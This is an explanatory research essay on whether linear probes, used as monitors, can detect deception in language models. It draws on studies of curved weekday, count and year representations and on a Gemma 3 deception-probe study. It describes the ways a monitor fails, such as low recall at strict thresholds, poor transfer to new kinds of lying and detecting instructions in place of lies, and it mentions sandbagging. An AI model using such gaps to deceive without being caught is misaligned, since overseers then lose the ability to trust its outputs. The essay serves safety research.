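# Whether deception and other safety-relevant properties have a geometry that linear monitors can read

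## What a linear monitor is and what counts as simple geometry

A large language model turns text into long lists of numbers, transforms those lists layer by layer, and ends with a probability for every word or word-fragment that could come next. Anyone who runs the model can record the lists along the way. A linear monitor is a small classifier that takes one of these lists, multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold. Developers and safety researchers want such monitors to detect things the model's text may not show, such as whether the model is lying, whether a user means harm, or whether the model distinguishes a test from real use.

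A linear monitor adds up entries with fixed weights, so it needs a simple geometry in which deceptive cases lie further along some straight direction than honest ones. Some concepts inside a language model have a different layout, such as the days of the week, which form a circle. Researchers disagree about how much this matters for deception and other safety-relevant properties, partly because they mean different things by "linear".

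### Activations and the residual stream

Today's language models are mostly transformers, which take in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a running vector for each token. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the residual stream. Each layer "reads" the stream by applying a linear map to it and "writes" by adding its output to it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the token's starting vector and the outputs of all the layers so far. An activation is the vector at one layer for one token. In the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which has 62 layers, each activation contains 5,376 numbers, and a 200-token reply produces 12,400 activations.

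This additive design is one reason to expect directions to matter. If an early layer adds a certain vector whenever the text is French, a later layer can recover that fact with a weighted sum. Elhage and colleagues also point out that the stream has no privileged basis, meaning that an engineer could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices to match, and get the same model behaviour. Researchers therefore speak of directions, which are unit vectors that may point anywhere in the space, rather than single coordinates. But the layers also apply nonlinear operations between reading from the stream and writing to it, and the architecture doesn't require every property to be represented along a line.

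### The linear probe and its attractions

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations to predict some property of the text or of the model's state. When it runs alongside a deployed model to flag behaviour, it serves as a monitor. The linear version computes

score(h) = w · h + b = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + w_d h_d + b

where h is the activation, d its number of coordinates, w a list of learned weights and b a learned constant, the bias. A logistic function σ usually squeezes the score into the range from 0 to 1, and the monitor flags the case if σ(w · h + b) exceeds a threshold τ. Training consists of finding the w and b that best predict the labels on a set of examples. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, for example, put factual questions to Gemma 3 models under instructions to answer honestly or falsely, recorded the activation at the last token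 of each answer, and fitted w and b to tell the two conditions apart. Other designs average the score over all tokens.

A linear probe's score depends only on an activation's position along the direction w. All activations with the same score lie on a flat surface at right angles to w, and the boundary is the surface where the score equals the threshold. A nonlinear probe, such as a small neural network, can have a boundary that is not flat.

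The first advantage of a linear monitor is that it needs little extra computation. The monitored model has already computed the activation, so applying the monitor to a 5,376-number vector takes only 5,376 multiplications, compared with roughly 27 billion for the model to process the token. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, report that probes use six orders of magnitude less computation than mid-sized language models used as monitors. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, estimate that their probes cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run as a prompted language model, although their best designs are more elaborate than a weighted sum. Google now uses probes to detect cyber misuse in user-facing versions of Gemini. A probe can also screen everything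 and pass only the doubtful cases to a classifier that needs more computation.

The other attraction of a linear monitor is access to information that the model's text doesn't reveal. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, an early trial of the method, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) argue that monitoring outputs alone is insufficient because a model might write harmless-looking text while its internal reasoning is misaligned. In the strict sense, a lie is a statement that the model represents as false. The evidence for a lie in this sense is inside the model, and a reader who doesn't know the facts may be unable to detect it from the text.

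### What "deception is linear" can mean

The general idea behind these monitors is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted two new papers using the phrase in 2022 and 447 in 2025, and they find that its meaning varies between papers. The circular representation of weekdays refutes the strong version, that all features are directions. The weak version, that some features are, is almost impossible to refute, because a defender can reply that any counterexample is not one of those features. Lee and colleagues propose that a claim of linearity should specify a model, a layer, a feature and a dataset, and should hold only if some choice of weights and bias brings the average error below a stated tolerance.

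Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on how the feature is defined. Lee and colleagues recount an experiment on a small model trained on records of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, which suggested that the model represented the board nonlinearly. When the experimenters relabelled the stones as "mine" and "yours" from the viewpoint of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%. The model did represent the board linearly, but by player rather than by colour. Nobody can rule out that "honest" and "deceptive" are similarly poor descriptions of what a model represents linearly.

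*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as equivalent. For example, stretching activation space along one axis turns a circle into an ellipse and changes the angles between directions, but flat boundaries stay flat. The stretch therefore preserves claims about whether a flat boundary separates two classes, but not claims about circles or right angles.

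For deception, it helps to keep four claims apart:

1. Separability: on one dataset, a flat boundary splits the honest cases from the deceptive ones.
2. A shared direction: the same direction does this for every kind of deception.
3. One-dimensionality: deception varies along a single dimension, so that the rest of the activation adds nothing about it.
4. Use: the model relies on that direction when it produces deceptive behaviour.

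Separability is much the easiest to show, and it implies none of the others.

Without a shared direction, a probe can separate one kind of deception perfectly and fail on another. Suppose that activations have two coordinates. When the model fabricates facts, its lies sit at (1, 0) and its honest answers at (−1, 0). When it plays a role, its lies sit at (0, 1) and its honest answers at (0, −1). A probe trained on fabricated facts learns the weights (1, 0), separates its own data perfectly, and gives every role-play case a score of zero. Real probes can do worse. In the 27-billion-parameter model, Kumar's probe for instructed falsehoods ranked nearly every pair of honest and deceptive cases correctly on its own kind of data. On cases where the model's answer contradicted its estimated belief, the same probe scored the honest case above the deceptive one about 85% of the time.

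The days of the week show that a property can be linearly separable without being one-dimensional. If the seven days are spaced evenly around a circle, they occupy two dimensions, yet one straight line separates Saturday and Sunday from the five working days without error. (No straight line separates Monday, Wednesday and Friday from the rest.) Kinds or degrees of deception could likewise be arranged along a curve, with all the honest answers on one side of it, and a linear probe for lying would still work perfectly well.

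Kumar's test of dimensionality illustrates how easily the claims are confused. He restricted his probes to the few directions along which activations vary most. With one such direction, the probes ranked between 61% and 80% of honest–deceptive pairs correctly, depending on model size; with five, they ranked more than 90% correctly. He concludes that the single-direction hypothesis fails. But a linear probe on five components still computes one weighted sum, so it still reads one direction. The result supports only the much weaker claim that the useful direction is not the direction of greatest variance.

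A probe can detect a property by reading information that the model doesn't use. Suppose that in some dataset two coordinates both rise whenever the model lies, but the later layers use only the first. A probe that reads the second coordinate would score perfectly, yet changing that coordinate would not affect the model's behaviour. Researchers usually test for use by steering, which means adding a vector to the activations and observing what the model does. In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz (2025) take up an argument, which they credit to Yetman and to Williams, that a feature must have this kind of causal role to count as a representation. They apply it to an experiment in which Anthropic's researchers amplified a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature until Claude 3 Sonnet said it was the bridge.

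Even a direction the model uses may differ from the probe's weights. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) distinguishes the vector that represents a feature from the vector that reads it. Suppose the model represents deception along (1, 0) and formal style along (1, 1). An activation with deception level *a* and formality level *f* is then (*a* + *f*, *f*). To recover *a* at any level of formality, a probe has to use the weights (1, −1), which are at 45 degrees to the deception vector. The probe measures deception exactly, but steering with its weights will also change the formality of the text.

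### Why separability on training data proves little

In a high-dimensional space, a flat boundary can fit almost any labelling. Three points in a plane, not all on one line, can be given two labels in eight ways, and a straight line can produce all eight. Four points at the corners of a square can be labelled in sixteen ways, and a line can produce all but the two in which each corner shares a label only with the corner diagonally opposite.

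The general count comes from a theorem of Thomas Cover's from 1965, which the textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) proves by adding one point at a time. For N points in general position in d dimensions (no three on a line, no four in a plane, and so on), the number of labellings that a flat boundary can produce is

C(N, d) = 2 × [ (N−1 choose 0) + (N−1 choose 1) + … + (N−1 choose d) ]

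As long as N is at most d + 1, this equals 2^N, the total number of possible labellings. The share falls to one half only when N reaches 2(d + 1).

Kumar trains on 1,200 (60%) of the 2,000 examples in each dataset, and the largest model's activations have 5,376 dimensions. With that many dimensions, a linear probe could have fitted the training set perfectly even if the labels "honest" and "deceptive" had been assigned by coin toss. The training set would need 10,754 examples before the share of possible labellings that a linear probe can fit perfectly fell to half. Real activations may occupy fewer dimensions, which would lower these numbers somewhat, but perfect separation of a training set is still almost no evidence about how a model represents deception.

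Testing on held-out examples shows whether a probe has only fitted noise. A probe fitted to coin tosses performs at chance on them, whereas Kumar's probes did almost as well as possible, so the activations do differ systematically between his two conditions. But the probes seem to have picked up the instruction to deceive, or something that goes with it. In 29–41% of his "deceptive" examples, the model disobeyed and gave the correct answer, and the probes scored these just as they scored the successful lies. The overall held-out score could not show this, and Kumar found it only by splitting the held-out deceptive cases into successful and failed lies. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) makes the same point about monitors for malicious content, where a near-perfect score of 0.998 need not mean that the monitor identifies the content at all.

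### AUROC and recall

That score, and most of the results in this field, are AUROC values. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that a detector gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. A value of 0.5 is chance, 1 is a perfect ranking, and below 0.5 the detector tends to score negative cases higher than positive ones. AUROC is convenient for comparing probes because it needs no threshold, but a monitor has to have one, so AUROC is rather misleading about monitors. Recall at a fixed false-positive rate is closer to how a monitor is used. It is the share of deceptive cases a monitor catches when its threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of honest cases.

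AUROC and recall at a 1% false positive rate can differ a great deal. Suppose honest scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and deceptive scores follow the same distribution shifted up by D. The difference between a random deceptive score and a random honest one then has mean D and standard deviation √2, so the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An AUROC of 0.95 requires D = 1.645 × √2 ≈ 2.33. The threshold that 1% of honest cases exceed is also about 2.33, which is the mean of the deceptive scores, so the monitor misses half the lies. Under the same assumptions, an AUROC of 0.99 gives a recall of about 83%, and 0.90 gives about 30%.

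Real scores can have longer tails than a normal distribution. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of deception by AI agents that use tools, reports a linear probe for falsified results with an AUROC of 0.979. For that AUROC, the normal model would predict a recall of about 71% at a 1% false-positive rate, but the probe caught 18.9% at that rate and 56.8% at 2%. The comparison is rough because the benchmark counts false alarms per turn and detections per whole run. Language-model monitors, which take more compute, also miss many cases at low false-positive rates. In McKenzie and colleagues' study of high-stakes conversations, the best language-model monitor caught 55% of cases at 1% false positives, and the best probe caught 43%.

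The strict threshold is hard to avoid when deception is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 is deceptive. In a million conversations, a monitor with 50% recall and a 1% false positive rate will find 50 of the 100 deceptive ones and raise about 10,000 false alarms.

### Four ways a linear monitor can fail

When a linear monitor misses deceptive cases, the curved geometry of the weekdays is only one possible reason, and the remedies differ.

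The model may encode the property nonlinearly. Suppose one coordinate of an activation records whether the model represents a claim as true, and another records whether the model affirms or denies it. A lie is a mismatch between the two. The four combinations form a square with the lies at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate the lies from the honest statements, but a probe that multiplies the two coordinates classifies every case correctly. When a linear probe fails for this reason, a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms it on held-out cases of the same kind. If some layer computes the mismatch and writes it into the residual stream as a third coordinate, the linear probe works again.

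A probe can also fail because training missed a good direction that exists. This happened in the example of fabricated facts and role-play, where the weights (1, 0) fail on role-play but the weights (1, 1) give every lie a score of 1 and every honest answer a score of −1. Joint training, in which one probe learns from several kinds of data at once, would have found the second set of weights. More varied training data fixes this kind of failure, which has nothing to do with curvature.

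The direction that represents a property sometimes changes with context. For example, lies might raise a coordinate in ordinary conversation and lower it during role-play. A linear probe fitted in either context would work there, but no single linear probe would work in both, however much data it was trained on. If the activations also encode the context, a nonlinear probe can learn how to interpret the coordinate in each one, so on pooled data this failure looks the same as nonlinear encoding. Fitting a separate linear probe in each context distinguishes the two cases.

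Finally, the model may not represent the property at all. A model that repeats a common misconception says something false without representing it as false, so there is no lie for any detector to find. The same could be true of a model that has learned in training to treat a false claim as fact. This is the hardest of the four possibilities to establish, because a failed search covers only the layers, tokens and probe types that researchers have tried.

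## What studies of weekdays, months and numbers found

The best evidence that language models represent some concepts along curves comes from calendar words and numbers. These are convenient to study because the correct layout is known in advance. For example, Tuesday follows Monday, and December is next to January. None of the experiments below involved deception, but they show what a curved representation looks like and that it causes less trouble for a linear probe than one might expect.

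### Circles for days and months

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for concepts that a model represents in two or more dimensions. Any two unrelated features can be plotted on a plane, so they needed a definition that excludes such pairs. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into parts *a* and *b* that either are statistically independent, so that p(*a*, *b*) = p(*a*)p(*b*), or never occur together. Latitude and longitude are reducible because they are roughly independent, and dog breeds are reducible because a dog has only one breed. A feature that can't be split this way is irreducible. A circle is irreducible because a point's horizontal coordinate leaves at most two possible vertical coordinates, however the axes are rotated.

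Real activations never fit such a definition exactly, so Engels and colleagues scored how close each candidate came. They found the candidates with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rebuilds each activation as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. They grouped dictionary vectors that point in similar directions, then rebuilt the activations from one group at a time to see what shapes they formed. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lay in order around a circle. Out of 1,000 groups, the days ranked 9th for irreducibility, the years 15th and the months 28th. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other interpretable multidimensional features.

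A circle may appear in a plot even if the model doesn't use it. GPT-2 has the circles, but it correctly answered only 8 of 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is" and 10 of 144 similar questions about months, which is about what guessing would give. Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 of the weekday questions and 143 of the month questions, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125.

To test whether the two better models use their circles, Engels and colleagues intervened at the token for the starting day. They fitted a linear map from the five main directions of variation to two coordinates, cos(2πα/7) and sin(2πα/7), where α is the day's number. Then they replaced those two coordinates with another day's, set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts, and ran the rest of the model. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as swapping in the other day's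 entire activation. When they set the coordinates to points across the plane in Mistral, the answer depended on the point's angle.

The experiment shows that the plane carries enough information to determine which day it is, but not that later layers add angles. *Spokes, Not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites later work by Feucht and colleagues in which a Llama model used base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. Engels and colleagues also found the circle with a pair of linear probes, one for the cosine and one for the sine. They agree that their circles are linear in the sense of lying in a flat subspace, and call them nonlinear only because that subspace has more than one dimension.

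### Why a continuous concept might form a curve

Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025), in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, offer a theory of where such shapes come from. A representation manifold is a curve or surface in activation space on which the values of one concept lie. Their theory treats a concept as a set of values with a distance between each pair. The distance between two dates, for example, is the number of days between them, counted the shorter way round the year.

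The first assumption is that values and directions in activation space correspond one to one, with nearby values having nearby directions. The manifold must then have the same overall form as the concept. A range of years gives a curve, the cycle of dates gives a loop, and a concept with *m* separate values gives *m* separate points.

Their second assumption is that the cosine of the angle between two directions falls as the distance *d* between the values grows, at least for nearby values: cos = g(*d*²), with g decreasing at zero. For vectors *u* and *v* of length 1, the squared straight-line distance is 2 − 2cos. Close to zero, g(*d*²) ≈ 1 + g′(0)*d*², so

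|u − v| ≈ √(−2g′(0)) × d

Adding up many small steps gives the paper's theorem that the length of a path on the manifold is proportional to the length of the matching path in the concept. The curve from March to June is therefore about as long as the curve from June to September, however much either one bends.

Modell and colleagues suggest why a curve would bend through more dimensions than necessary. Each layer starts by applying linear maps to the residual stream. A linear map can recover a value *z* from a simple arc, and if the activation also has coordinates proportional to *z*² and *z*³, a linear map can compute any cubic polynomial in *z*. On this account, models bend their representations because bending makes more functions of the concept linearly readable, which would also help linear probes.

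The theory proposed by Modell and colleagues did fairly well on the cases they tried. For years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, order along the curve matched calendar order with a rank correlation of 0.97. The years were not evenly spaced, however, and recent ones took up more of the curve. When the researchers replaced each year with log(2019 − year), using the year of GPT-2's release, distances between years on this new scale correlated with distances along the curve at 0.99. They chose the scale after even spacing had failed, so the 0.99 is weaker evidence than it looks. Dates in an OpenAI embedding model reached 0.97 without rescaling, and colours fitted only weakly. The method also needs a sensible initial guess about distances within a concept, which the researchers expect to be difficult for a concept such as emotion.

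### What linear probes recover from curves

The clearest example of a linear probe reading a curved representation comes from Anthropic. In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text, which requires tracking the number of characters since the last break. They averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages formed a twisting curve, and six dimensions held 95% of its variation. A linear probe still predicted the count with an R² of 0.985.

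Gurnee and colleagues give two reasons why the model uses a curve even though a linear probe works well. With 150 positions on a line, the model would need either enormous vectors or gaps too small to stand out from noise. A linear map can also rotate a curve, whereas it can only stretch and shift positions on a line. Some attention heads, which move information between tokens, rotate the curve for the current count so that it lines up, slightly offset, with the curve for the line width. This signals that the line is nearly full. In late layers, the number of characters remaining and the length of the next word vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates words that fit from words that don't. On real text, such a boundary predicted line breaks with an AUROC of 0.91. Swapping in another count within the six dimensions changed the model's line breaks, which shows that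 the model uses the curve. T-Tech's follow-up, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, reports features in open models that respond most strongly at particular positions in the line and have no simple linear trend.

Gurnee and colleagues also report that they made little progress with their first probes because, in hindsight, they had trained them on quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly, such as a blend of position and line width. The Othello probes for black and white stones had the same problem.

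A model has to represent many concepts in one activation, and it seems to do so by adding their vectors together, which researchers call superposition. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, developed a probe to recover one concept's curve from the sum. An ordinary linear probe has a fixed target, such as the year. Modell's probe also learns the target. It looks for a function f of the concept value *z*, along with weights *w* and a bias *b*, that minimise

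Σ (f(z) − w · x − b)²

where *x* is the activation, f has mean zero and variance one, and penalties discourage jagged functions and large weights. It then looks for another function uncorrelated with those already found, and so on. Each function is something about the concept that a linear probe can read, and regressing the activations on all of them gives the curve.

Modell tried this on Llama 2-7b with the titles of 29,503 songs, films and books released between 1950 and 2020. The most readable function was close to the year itself. After a rotation, the top five functions picked out decades, although their R² on held-out titles was only 0.34 to 0.44. Adding vectors along a three-dimensional version of the curve shifted the release years the model gave, most effectively around layers 8 and 14. Modell estimates that the largest models might need tens of thousands of examples, whereas each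 of Kumar's deception datasets has 2,000.

In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) studied something closer to belief. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of integers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one matched the true distribution, so it had in effect estimated the mean and the spread. When they varied the mean from 300 to 700 and kept the spread fixed, the activations traced a curve. A linear classifier with one direction for each of nine means identified the correct mean 87% of the time at the first layer and 99% at the last. But a probe trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse the further along the curve they applied it, and they concluded that no single direction works across the whole range.

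Probe accuracy is ambiguous evidence of curvature. Even if the numbers lay on a perfectly straight line, a probe with its threshold between 300 and 350 would label both 400 and 450 as "high" and get half of them wrong, though its direction still ranked them correctly. The steering experiment is better evidence. Moving an activation for 300 halfway along the straight line to 700 gave predictions with much too wide a spread, while moving it along the curve roughly preserved the spread. The midpoint of a straight line between two points on a curve generally lies off the curve, so straight-line steering can go wrong even when linear probes read the curved representation without difficulty.

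### Seven spokes instead of a ring

If a model represents the days of the week on a continuous ring, the positions between Monday and Tuesday should mean something. Two results suggested that they do. Engels and colleagues found that the phrase "very late on Monday" moves Mistral's activation slightly towards Tuesday. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reported that moving activations along a curve through the seven days changed the model's output smoothly, and that distances in activation space matched distances between outputs.

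Gupta and colleagues tested both findings, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. They averaged the activations for each day and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven averages. Then they took sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train," moved the activation at the day's token around the curve in equal steps, and recorded the effect at the end of the sentence. At layer 2, the output changed in jumps, with little change near each day and rapid change between days. At layer 28, close to the output, the change was smoother, as in the earlier study. Few layers remain after layer 28 to amplify or suppress differences, so smooth steering there is weak evidence about how the model treats positions between days.

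Gupta and colleagues also measured sensitivity, meaning how far the layer-28 activation moves when the layer-2 activation changes slightly. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day. Low-sensitivity regions extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel. Earlier studies had found that models are insensitive around naturally occurring activations, so they interpreted the pattern as seven discrete states.

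The strength of the pattern depends on the measurement. Small changes along the ring had 3.7 times as much effect at points between days as at the days themselves in Llama, 6.7 times in Mistral and 1.3 times in GPT-2 XL. Measured over all directions together, the ratios fell to 1.12, 1.30 and 1.01, so the overall pattern disappeared in GPT-2 XL. Some of the effect came from the output scores for the weekday names, but seven peaks remained when those scores were excluded. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the cause of these insensitive regions is unclear, and that low sensitivity may not be a reliable sign of natural activations.

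The search for something that occupies the gaps between days is more convincing. Time of day was the obvious candidate. Across 22 clock hours, 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the weekday ring. Clock times moved activations around the ring by at most 6.3 degrees, about as far as phrases such as "very rainy" did, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Steering halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by about a minute, while a change of the same size in a direction off the ring shifted it by one to two hours.

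Uncertainty between days didn't fill the gaps either. In sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," a more even split should push the activation towards the middle of the arc between the two days. Instead it stayed lined up with one of the days and moved towards the centre of the ring, by 21–27% at an even split. (Neighbouring days were too close together for a clean test, but pairs two or three days apart showed the pattern clearly.)

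In natural text, the words before a weekday mostly shifted the activations for all seven days together, without turning the ring. Across 32,799 web excerpts ending in a weekday, activations for the same day scattered by about 0.65 of the ring's radius, not much less than the 0.90 between neighbouring days. Gupta and colleagues then replaced the day in each excerpt with each of the other six and subtracted the average activation of the seven versions, which removed the shared shift. The scatter fell to 0.23, and seven separate clusters appeared.

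Gupta and colleagues show that a smooth curve fitted through a handful of averages is poor evidence of a continuous representation. Their result doesn't count against the curves for release years or character counts, since weekdays are discrete and they leave continuous concepts such as colour for future work. It is also compatible with the theory of Modell and colleagues, under which a concept with seven values should give seven points.

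### When a curve defeats a linear probe

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Saturday and Sunday both have a projection of cos(π/7) ≈ 0.90 on the direction that points midway between them. Friday and Monday have projections of 0.22, Tuesday and Thursday −0.62, and Wednesday −1. Any threshold between 0.22 and 0.90 therefore isolates the weekend.

Monday, Wednesday and Friday are different. Going round the circle from Monday, the labels run in, out, in, out, in, out, out, which makes six changes per lap. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so it allows only two changes. A boundary defined by a polynomial of degree *n* crosses at most 2*n* times, so six changes need at least the third degree. One boundary that works is

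(0.8 − h · m₁)(0.8 − h · m₂)(0.8 − h · m₃) = 0

where *h* is the activation and m₁, m₂ and m₃ are the positions of Monday, Wednesday and Friday. Each factor is negative only at its own day, so the product is negative at those three days and positive at the other four.

If the activations have two more dimensions, these can contain a second circle that the days go round three times as fast. The order on that circle is Monday, Saturday, Thursday, Tuesday, Sunday, Friday, Wednesday, so Friday, Wednesday and Monday are neighbours. A straight line separates these three from the other days, with projections of at least 0.62 for the three and at most −0.22 for the others. The full path through four dimensions bends more than the original circle, yet a linear probe can now pick out the three days, which it could not do before.

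A linear probe can separate the seven days into every possible grouping if their points span six dimensions, meaning that no flat five-dimensional space contains them all. By Cover's count, that makes 128 groupings, compared with 44 when the points lie on a plain circle.

In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, the seven averages span six dimensions. That alone proves little, since seven averages in a space of thousands of dimensions almost always do. The extra dimensions help a linear monitor only if the differences between averages in them are large compared with the scatter of individual activations. If the second circle had a tenth of the radius of the first, the gap around Monday, Wednesday and Friday would shrink from 0.85 to 0.085, and modest noise would hide it.

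Shifts caused by context can cause more errors in a linear probe than curvature does. A weekend probe with its threshold in the middle of the gap has a margin of 0.34 on each side. The scatter in natural text is 0.65, or about 0.46 along any one direction if it is equal in both dimensions of the plane. If it is also normally distributed, a probe that used only that plane would misclassify about 23% of Saturdays and Sundays. Gupta and colleagues could still identify the day almost perfectly at its own token, presumably because other dimensions contain information that the plane lacks.

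### What would have to hold for deception

These findings could carry over to deception only if it had values that vary by degree or run in a cycle. Deception may vary by degree, since a model can be more or less confident that a claim is false, and an answer can be more or less misleading. The curves that Sarfati and colleagues found for a model's own estimates may be relevant here, because a lie in the strict sense depends on what the model believes. But deception datasets mostly label answers as either honest or deceptive, and under the theory of Modell and colleagues, a concept with two values gives two points, which a flat boundary can always separate. Deception also has no obvious cycle, and there is no obvious distance between lies that is as natural as the number of days between two dates.

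A linear monitor can still work when a graded form of deception lies on a curve. If honest answers, half-truths and outright lies fall in that order along a straight line, no single threshold can isolate the half-truths, because the outright lies score even higher. If the line bends so that the three sit at (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 0), the weights (0, 1) can isolate the half-truths, and the weights (1, 1) can flag half-truths and lies together.

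Curvature is a problem for a linear monitor only if the representation occupies few dimensions and honest and deceptive values alternate along it, as Monday, Wednesday and Friday alternate with the other days. Superposition favours using few dimensions, and Claude 3.5 Haiku represents 150 character counts in about six. There is much less reason to expect alternation. If answers change from honest to deceptive only once along an arc, a single straight line can separate them.

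The line-breaking study also suggests that models may arrange their representations so that a decision they need to make becomes linear. The same might happen in a model that has to act differently when it lies, though this is speculative. Line breaks are common in training text, and Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the neatness of what they found reflects how well the model does the task. Strategic deception is presumably much rarer in that text, so its representation may be messier.

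The last condition is that the model uses the geometry. Intervening on the representations of weekdays, character counts and release years changed behaviour in each case, so any curve for deception might well affect behaviour too. But GPT-2 had a circle for weekdays even though it could not do weekday arithmetic, and Gupta and colleagues cite evidence that circular layouts can arise from correlations in the training data. A monitor can work even if the model doesn't use the geometry, since it only has to detect deception, but it then relies on a correlation that may not hold in new situations.

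Researchers could test for a deception manifold with the methods they used on weekdays. They would collect answers that mislead to different degrees, fit a curve through the average activations for each degree, and move activations along that curve at an early layer to see whether the answers become misleading gradually or in jumps. They would also need to check that ordinary conversations produce activations at the intermediate positions, a test the weekday ring failed.

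## Linear and nonlinear detectors compared on the same lies

Researchers can test whether linear monitors miss anything by training a linear and a nonlinear probe on the same activations and labels, then comparing their scores on held-out examples. This takes less work than mapping a deception manifold. If a model encodes lies nonlinearly, for example with lies at two opposite corners of a square and honest statements at the other two, the nonlinear probe should score clearly higher.

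Comparing linear and nonlinear probes is informative only if the linear probe makes enough errors for a better probe to correct, and if the labels identify lies rather than something correlated with them. Kumar's study, which makes the comparison at four model sizes, has problems with both conditions.

### Kumar's hypotheses and datasets

Kumar worked with the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models of 1, 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters. He set out four hypotheses about how the models encode deception and fixed the predictions before collecting data.

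| Hypothesis | Claim | Main predictions | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction | One vector w gives the probability of deception as σ(w · h + b) | A probe trained on one dataset reaches an AUROC of 0.90 on the others; extra dimensions don't help | Rejected |
| Subspace | Different kinds of deception use different directions within a small flat space | Several components stand out from chance; extra dimensions help | Weakly supported |
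| Cone | Deception points along positive combinations of a few directions, never the opposite way | Activations lean to one side | Inconclusive |
| Entropy | Probes detect the model's uncertainty about the next token | Probe scores correlate with entropy above 0.8; removing entropy lowers the AUROC by more than 0.10 | Rejected |

Each of his three datasets has 1,000 honest and 1,000 deceptive examples. The first pairs the honest and deceptive instructions described earlier with factual questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions and the multiple-choice exam MMLU. The second consists of role-play scenarios that call for a character to deceive. The third comes from the MASK benchmark and contains answers that contradict an estimate of the model's belief.

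Kumar tried to establish what the model believes only in the third dataset, so only that one contains lies in the strict sense. For the factual questions, he checked whether the reply contained the correct answer, and the role-play had no fixed answer to check. He also planned a dataset on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, but no model produced more than one usable example.

### A ceiling that hides any nonlinear gain

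Kumar's nonlinear probe was a small neural network with 256 hidden units. He compared it with a full linear probe and with the restricted probes mentioned earlier, which used only the top principal components (the perpendicular directions of greatest variation, calculated without the labels). On the factual questions, the AUROCs at each model's best layer were:

| Detector | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
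|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top component alone | 0.609 | 0.661 | 0.804 | 0.672 |
| Top 3 components | 0.816 | 0.963 | 0.845 | 0.819 |
| Top 5 components | 0.908 | 0.981 | 0.938 | 0.990 |
| Top 50 components | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.994 | 0.999 |
| Full linear probe | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Neural network | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.999 |

The network scored 0.001 higher than the full linear probe in the two smaller models and 0.001 lower in the two larger ones. Kumar concludes that nonlinear structure is negligible.

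The linear probe left the network almost no room for improvement. The test set has 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples, which make 40,000 honest-deceptive pairs. An AUROC of 0.998, the lowest of the four linear scores, means that the probe ranked about 80 of those pairs wrongly. A single honest answer that outscored every deceptive one would produce 200 wrong pairs, so one odd example could account for all of the probe's ranking errors. The result rules out an arrangement like the square, where a linear probe would do no better than chance, but this test can't reveal any nonlinear structure that would matter in harder cases. Kumar reports network scores only for this dataset. The linear probes did badly in his tests with new styles and new kinds of deception, so a network would have had plenty of room for a gain there.

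The labels are the other problem, because the probes gave the same scores to successful lies and to cases where the model disobeyed and told the truth. For the 27B model, the AUROC was 1.000 on questions where the lie succeeded and 0.998 where it failed. (The sorting is a bit noisy. One reply that placed *South Pacific* in World War II counted as a successful lie because it didn't contain the string "WWII".) Kumar accepts that the probes detect when the model is working under a deceptive instruction, but suggests they could still monitor intent, since a model under such an instruction may be worth flagging even when it answers correctly.

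Two other results fit that reading. A classifier based on word frequencies scored between about 0.48 and 0.56, so word choice carried little information about whether the model was lying. But the instruction stays in the model's context while it writes, so activations at later tokens can still carry information about it. The linear probes also passed 0.98 within the first 15–20% of the layers, which seems early for the model to represent its answer as false, but not for it to represent an instruction. For this reason, Kumar excluded the first 30% of layers when choosing the best one, though later layers can also contain information about the instruction.

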